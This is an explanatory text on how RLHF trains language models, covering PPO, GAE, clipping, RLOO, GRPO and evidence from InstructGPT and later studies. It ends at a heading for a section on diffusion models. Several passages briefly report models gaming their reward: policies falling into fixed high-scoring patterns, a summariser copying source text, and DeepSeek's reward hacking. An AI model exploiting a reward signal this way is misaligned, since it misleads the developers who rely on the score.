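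## How does PPO train a language model on the learned reward?

RLHF uses the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point while training raises the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study on text, already included the penalty, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives the objective in that form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

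Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it preserves variety, so that the policy does not settle on one way of answering too early. The penalty does not guarantee that a higher score means a better response.

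### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective, the reference model cancels:

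$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose only three responses are possible. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors and normalising gives about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 changes them to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The expected reward is 0.70 under the reference model, 1.35 with $\beta=1$ and 1.76 with $\beta=0.5$. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.32 with $\beta=1$ and 0.92 with $\beta=0.5$. Halving $\beta$ therefore adds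 less reward than the first step did, but increases the divergence more.

A response that the reference model would never produce keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Human comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant, which has no effect because it cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

The formula is impossible to apply directly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ responses of 100 tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula and avoids computing $Z$. PPO instead samples responses and moves the policy towards the optimum in small steps.

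Training probably stops well short of the optimum. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 when they trained InstructGPT with RLHF. With that value, an extra point of reward would, at the optimum, multiply a response's probability relative to another response by $e^{50}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point difference means only that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

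### One round of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, it uses four networks:

- The policy writes the responses.
- The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
- The reward model, which is frozen like the reference model, scores finished responses.
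- The value network predicts, from the prompt and the tokens so far, how much reward is still to come. It trains alongside the policy.

For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward model and the value network had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. Developers keep only the policy after training.

Each round of PPO starts with a batch of prompts, 512 for InstructGPT. The policy samples a response to each prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score once it is complete, so this stage needs no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, which comes to 500 rounds.

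The next step is to combine the score with the KL penalty. The training program compares the probability that the policy gave each token with the probability that the reference model gives it. The reward for token $t$ of a response with $n$ tokens is

$$R_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

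where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it wrote the response. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, then with $\beta=0.02$ the token costs $0.02\times\log 2 = 0.014$. A token that the policy considers less likely than the reference model does earns a small bonus. The logarithms add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, and their average over many sampled responses is the KL divergence.

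### Which tokens deserve the credit?

A single score for a whole response does not show which tokens made it good or bad. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, using a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who used it to teach simulated robots to walk. Write $V(s_t)$ for the value network's prediction just before token $t$. The temporal-difference error measures how far things went better than predicted over one token:

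$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Ouyang and colleagues used no discount, which means $\gamma=1$. After the last token there is no reward left to come, so the value there is zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds the current error to the later ones, with weights that shrink at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

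The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value network. In an example without the KL penalty, a three-token response gets a final score of 1. The value network predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.2 before the third, so the errors are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.8.

With $\lambda=0$, these errors are the advantages. The second token becomes less likely because the prediction fell after it. With $\lambda=1$, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that token. This gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, so all three tokens become more likely. A common intermediate setting, $\lambda=0.95$, gives 0.44, 0.36 and 0.80.

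If the second token was a mistake that the third repaired, $\lambda=0$ correctly penalises the second, but if the prediction of 0.2 was wrong, it penalises a good token. With $\lambda=1$, errors in the value network do not bias the gradient, but the estimates are noisier because each token's advantage also depends on everything sampled after it. Schulman and colleagues treated $\lambda$ as a compromise between bias and noise. Later experiments suggest that language models need little of this compromise.

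### Clipping the updates

Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO allows for this with the ratio between the token's current probability and its old one:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Maximising $\rho_t\hat{A}_t$ without any limit could change the policy far more than one batch of evidence justifies, so PPO maximises a clipped version:

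$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token is now 1.3 times as likely as when the policy sampled it, and its advantage is +2. The unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 2.4. PPO uses the minimum, 2.4, which stays the same if the probability changes slightly, so the gradient for this token is zero. The token was a good choice, but its probability has already risen enough for this round.

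If the advantage is −2, the two terms are −2.6 and −2.4. The minimum is now the unclipped −2.6, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient continues to lower the token's probability. This correction is useful because the probability has risen when it should have fallen, which can happen when updates for other tokens change the shared parameters. Taking the minimum therefore removes the gradient only when the probability has moved past the clipping limit in the right direction.

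Clipping limits how much the policy changes within a round, but each round starts from wherever the last one ended. Over 500 rounds, small changes could add up to a very different model. The KL penalty limits this cumulative change because it measures distance from a reference model that stays fixed throughout training.

The value network trains on the same batch by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns that followed. After these updates, the responses come from an earlier version of the model, so the next round begins with new ones. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into eight parts and took one gradient step on each, so they used every response only once.

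Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without a limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, mostly because training on one task produced a policy far worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Penalising the KL divergence from the previous policy, the main alternative, averaged 0.74 at best. The policies were tiny networks that began with random behaviour, so the result may not carry over to a pretrained language model.

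### Preserving what the model learned in pretraining

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test scored out of 100. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 originally, 65.9 after supervised fine-tuning, and 52.0 after PPO. Translation from French to English also got worse.

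Their remedy was to continue some pretraining during reinforcement learning. The resulting method, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

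The coefficient $c$ was 27.8, and training used eight times as many pretraining examples as sampled responses. PPO-ptx brought the SQuADv2 score back to 69.9. On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage, it recovered most of the loss, scoring 33.3, compared with 27.8 for plain PPO and 35.3 for GPT-3. Labellers liked the PPO and PPO-ptx models about equally.

A stronger KL penalty also keeps the policy close to an earlier model, but it did not fully replace the extra term when Ouyang and colleagues tried it on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the original pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. Raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, did not fully eliminate the performance drops on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the models only on responses to the training prompts, so it does not directly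 protect abilities that those prompts do not exercise.

Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Chinese model. Its scores on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions from 52 disciplines, fell after PPO, and mixing in pretraining data made the drop smaller.

### Which details keep training stable?

PPO's basic formula leaves many settings unspecified, and training can fail without obvious signs in the loss or the reward. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a plain version of PPO, the loss converged and the reward rose, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The model had fallen into fixed patterns that scored well. Its responses had become longer and more predictable, and its KL divergence from the starting model had grown. The researchers recommend monitoring response length, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable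 the model finds a text) and KL divergence rather than relying on the reward or the loss.

They then changed one part of the algorithm at a time. The KL penalty at each token mattered most. With a coefficient of 0.05, training remained stable for longer, and the responses improved while the policy stayed very close to the supervised model. Anthropic had earlier reported that the penalty had little effect, but had used a coefficient of only 0.001. A bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied could also stabilise training, but it was very sensitive to its settings and had no clear advantage over the penalty.

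Adjusting the scale of the rewards mattered less. Dividing them by their running standard deviation did not help. Also subtracting the mean and clipping extreme values kept training stable for a while, but the same fixed patterns looked likely to appear in longer runs. Normalising and clipping the advantages had a similar effect, so the researchers recommend adjusting only the rewards.

Applying PPO directly to the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first, severely degraded its command of language. The value network's starting point mattered less, since initializing it from the reward model or the supervised model led to similar final results. Training the value network for a while before updating the policy did make the early rounds smoother.

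Zheng and colleagues combined the settings that worked into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips the rewards, applies the KL penalty, trains the value network in advance, limits gradient size, discards old responses quickly and mixes in pretraining data. Training with PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. The evidence for the individual settings is weaker because it is mostly training curves for one model on a subset of the Chinese data. The researchers say they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

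Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found that clipping, the defining feature of PPO, hardly mattered for language models. In their runs, it affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the results, if anything. When they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0 on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell at each step, so relying more on the value network's predictions made training worse.

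Ahmadian and colleagues explain that a pretrained language model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its samples vary much less than the actions of an untrained robot, and the policy changes slowly. Their findings are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues, whose most important constraint was the KL penalty, because Ahmadian and colleagues kept that penalty. The two studies suggest that limiting the policy's distance from the reference model is more important in RLHF than limiting each update.

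### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

If the value network's predictions are of little use, a simpler algorithm can do without them. Ahmadian and colleagues treated the whole response as a single action, because the reward model only scores complete responses. They then used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, with a baseline computed from other responses to the same prompt. This method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $k$ responses and gives response $i$ the advantage

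$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for the whole response after subtracting the KL penalty. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The last one's baseline is the average of 1, 2 and 3, so its advantage is +4. The others have advantages of about −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Every token in a response receives the same advantage.

Leaving out a response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient remains correct on average. RLOO needs three networks instead of four, but it has to generate several responses to each prompt.

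The experiments used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding in a dialogue, and two pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries with reference summaries, and the dialogue responses with those people had preferred in the original data. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
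|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a value network, no clipping, $\lambda=1$ | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The simpler methods outperformed PPO in all three settings. PPO's large deficit on the Llama model is suspicious, though, because its responses there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. That looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of PPO. RLOO's results on Pythia dialogue also got worse with more samples, so differences of a few points may be noise. The researchers did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human judges. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that RLHF needs all of PPO's components.

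### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also replaces the value network with a comparison among responses. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

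The four rewards from the earlier example have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. As in RLOO, all the tokens in a response share its advantage. Unlike RLOO, GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

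Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective instead of part of the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the rewards' scale, so rewards of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. This helps when a reward model's scores are too close together, but it also enlarges differences that may only be error. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised both divisions in the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens, so each token is penalised too little.

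*DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, but did not compare it directly with PPO. DeepSeek's researchers later compared the two on mathematics problems in the supplement to their 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ did much worse than GRPO, but PPO with $\lambda=1$ did nearly as well. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' findings on $\lambda$ and suggests that some of PPO's poor results come from its default settings. GRPO's clearest advantage is then that it needs no value network, which saves memory and computing power and leaves less to tune.

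After the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, GRPO and its variants became the most common algorithms in published work on reasoning models. Alibaba used GRPO with a learned reward model for Qwen2.5. For later Qwen3 models, its researchers developed GSPO, which calculates one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. ByteDance's DAPO lets a token's probability rise further in one update than it can fall. ByteDance also developed VAPO, which keeps PPO's value network, and reported better results on competition mathematics than with DAPO. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about the algorithms behind their 2026 models, so it is unclear how widely the strongest systems use these methods.

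Most of the evidence for GRPO comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A learned reward is less reliable, and when the responses in a group are all fluent and similar, their scores may differ mainly because of the reward model's errors. For training on human preferences, the evidence against PPO therefore still comes from fairly small experiments, such as those of Ahmadian and colleagues.

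## How much does it improve instruction following?

Researchers test whether RLHF makes a language model more useful by having people, or another model in their place, compare its outputs with those of models trained in other ways. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023. The early ones trained models to write cheerful sentences, and the later ones trained them to follow almost any request.

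### Early tests on style and summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. They also preferred the positive continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained on scores from an automatic classifier for product reviews. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

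Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model summarised Reddit posts and news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the model copied 71% of its sentences straight from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

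Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained no unsupported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a labeller can check a copied sentence quickly. Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model reduced copying to 6% of sentences for Reddit and 30% for news, but only 11 of the 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of the 30 news summaries were then accurate. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged by a different notion of quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

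In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit task with larger models and supervised the labellers much more closely. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches to check quality between batches. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons.

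This time the summaries were not just copied text. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Labellers gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the reference summaries.

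Part of this advantage came from length, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After they controlled for length, people still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. The reward model also had some bias towards length. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

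The models also did well on news articles, although they were fine-tuned only on Reddit posts. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. This suggests that it had learned something about summarising in general, not just the style of Reddit posts. However, Stiennon and colleagues did not collect an equal amount of high-quality human demonstrations, because the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelling. The experiment therefore cannot show whether spending the same effort on writing better examples would have closed the gap.

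### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF from a single task to the varied prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and others asked for ideas, answers, rewriting or conversation. The InstructGPT models they trained had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the main test, labellers compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

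Labellers preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with a carefully written introduction that put it into an instruction-following mode, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

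The test prompts came from people who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Even so, the small model's win over the large one mainly shows that plain text prediction is a poor way to respond to instructions, not that the small model contained as much knowledge.

The researchers also hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But both groups came from the same contracting companies, and the original labellers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, so their agreement is only weak evidence of what users elsewhere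 would prefer.

InstructGPT followed some instructions that were rare in its fine-tuning data, which was more than 96% English. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced a list of more story prompts. The researchers chose such examples by hand and did not measure how often the behaviour occurred. In one of their examples of failure, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It hedged at length when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, perhaps because labellers had been told to reward humility about uncertain answers. It also struggled with instructions that had several constraints.

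### What did reinforcement learning add?

InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 comes from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Comparing it with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model 73.4% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model can be used to roughly divide the improvement over GPT-3 between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and its 73.4% win rate over the supervised model to a difference of 1.02. Reinforcement learning would then account for nearly 60% of the improvement, and the supervised model would beat GPT-3 about 67% of the time. But this calculation assumes that score differences add up, which does not fit these data well. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned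 GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks written as instructions, and this version beat the supervised model 29.8% of the time. Adding the score differences gives a predicted win rate of 87% for InstructGPT over the FLAN version, but the measured rate was 78%.

The FLAN result also shows how much the choice of training prompts matters. A model trained on roughly a million academic examples did worse on customers' prompts than one trained on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets because a program can grade them, made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

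The second stage used new human data, the labellers' rankings, as well as reinforcement learning, so the 73.4% figure measures what the two together added to demonstrations rather than the effect of the algorithm alone. The extra training used little compute compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second), against 4.9 for the supervised model and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

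The two stages had clearly different effects on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The table gives automatic scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on this test and six others. Higher is better on all seven. The PPO-ptx column shows scores for the final InstructGPT model. "With examples" means the prompt contained some solved problems.

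| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), with examples | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| RTE (judging whether a conclusion follows), with examples | 61.4% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 76.5% |
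| QuAC (questions about a passage), with examples | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage), no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers by 23 percentage points but the share of answers that were both true and informative by only two, because the supervised model often avoided falsehood by saying nothing useful. Most of the gain in true and informative answers came with reinforcement learning. The size of the gain depends on the prompt and the method of measurement. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave such answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement in human ratings "small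 but significant". When the prompt included sample questions and an instruction to decline when uncertain, the final InstructGPT model gave true and informative answers 31.5% of the time, against 24.2% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 when it had to rely on a supplied text, as in summarising. Labellers found made-up information in 21% of its responses and 41% of GPT-3's.

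Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both lowered scores on some standard benchmarks. On DROP without examples, supervised fine-tuning cut the score from 27.5 to 15.8, and PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into reinforcement learning, did not restore it. On QuAC, the supervised model improved on GPT-3, plain PPO fell well below it, and PPO-ptx recovered the loss. On HellaSwag and RTE, the final model outperformed GPT-3.

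### Generalisation and diversity

InstructGPT's developers compared each stage mainly on the kind of prompt they had used in training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested what happens when the prompts change. All their main models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO and with best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as PPO but no reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the outputs.

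On summarization, best-of-16, which keeps the summary that the reward model scores highest, did best, followed by PPO and then supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same on Reddit posts like those used in training and on news articles, and all three methods got worse by about the same amount on news. The reward model generalized well, predicting 75.8% of human choices on Reddit and 71.6% on news. For this task, a good reward model therefore improved the summaries without any reinforcement learning, but this required generating 16 summaries for each one used.

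PPO did best on general instructions. Kirk and colleagues tested models from AlpacaFarm, an existing research project, on prompts like those in training, on a mixture of prompts from other datasets, and on prompts with several steps that build on each other. Performance fell about equally for all the methods on the mixture, but it fell much less for PPO than for the others on the multi-step prompts. This is the study's clearest evidence that RLHF generalises better, but it comes from one hard test set, one base model and GPT-4's judgement. The supervised model had also learned by imitating text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself been through RLHF, so the study did not compare PPO with training on human demonstrations alone.

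RLHF also made the outputs less varied. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. By both measures, the PPO model's summaries of a post were much more alike than the supervised model's. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike under PPO. Best-of-16 summaries did not, which suggests that the way PPO optimises caused this, not the reward model alone.

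Strengthening the KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries and further reduced the diversity of summaries for the same post. For instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work on long responses. The loss of diversity was therefore well established only for summaries.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that PPO reduced diversity, both on Reddit summaries and on the general instructions in UltraFeedback. Adding a reward for novel text raised diversity on the summaries by an average of 18.3% over PPO for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one, without a large loss of quality. At least part of the loss of diversity therefore seems avoidable.

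Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's outputs. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes this partly to small, curated datasets, which lead a model to learn the dominant patterns and neglect rarer ones. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished texts, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and found that both reduced the variety of answers, reinforcement learning much more so. The model trained with reinforcement learning was more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but left more problems unsolved after many attempts.

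Pretrained models are often well calibrated, meaning that when they give an answer a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), RLHF can also destroy this calibration by shifting too much probability onto the most likely answers.

Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) examined the internal features of models trained both ways. Supervised fine-tuning quickly created specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved those of the base model. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement-learning model worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its performance on new tasks.

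*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), however, found that supervised models could match or exceed reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks if the training data used varied prompts and included worked reasoning. When every example used the same prompt, the models tied their behaviour to its wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning could generalise better when its data was carefully mixed and drew on as many generated responses as reinforcement learning would use. Neither result shows what happens with a reward learned from human preferences, but both suggest that Kirk and colleagues' comparison might have come out differently with better supervised data.

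### Preference rewards in current training

InstructGPT's win rates are now mainly of historical interest because its baseline was a raw language model from 2020. Laboratories still use learned preference rewards but combine them with other signals, as several technical reports from 2025 explain. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba describes three kinds of reward used across more than 20 types of task. Rules check answers and formats where possible. If a question has a reference answer but no fixed answer format, another language model compares the response with the reference. A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses to open-ended questions that have no reference answer.

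DeepSeek similarly trained its R1 model with rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic, and a learned reward for general helpfulness. Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the preference pairs used to train the learned reward. DeepSeek used the learned reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because training with it for longer led to reward hacking. For the later model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a language model judged responses to general requests against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt.

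Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes rubrics in detail. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, the model compares pairs of its own responses against a set of criteria, some written by human annotators. It first learned to make these comparisons partly from preference datasets. Programs check whether responses follow instructions that can be verified exactly, such as a word limit. Human preferences still influence the reward, but some of that influence is indirect.

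The leading American companies disclose less. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic lists human feedback and AI feedback based on written principles among its training methods, and says that paid workers help through "preference selection". In January 2026 the company added that Claude uses its constitution, a document describing its intended character and behaviour, to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its reinforcement learning combines signals about correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions reward modelling, checkable rewards and model-generated rewards.

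None of these three companies' documents gives the number of human comparisons, the weight of each reward or the result of training without human preferences. Preference data is still most clearly useful for open-ended writing, tone and general helpfulness, because no program can check them. There is no public data on how much human comparisons still add on these tasks beyond what AI judges and rubrics provide.

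## How can a diffusion model be trained by reinforcement learning?

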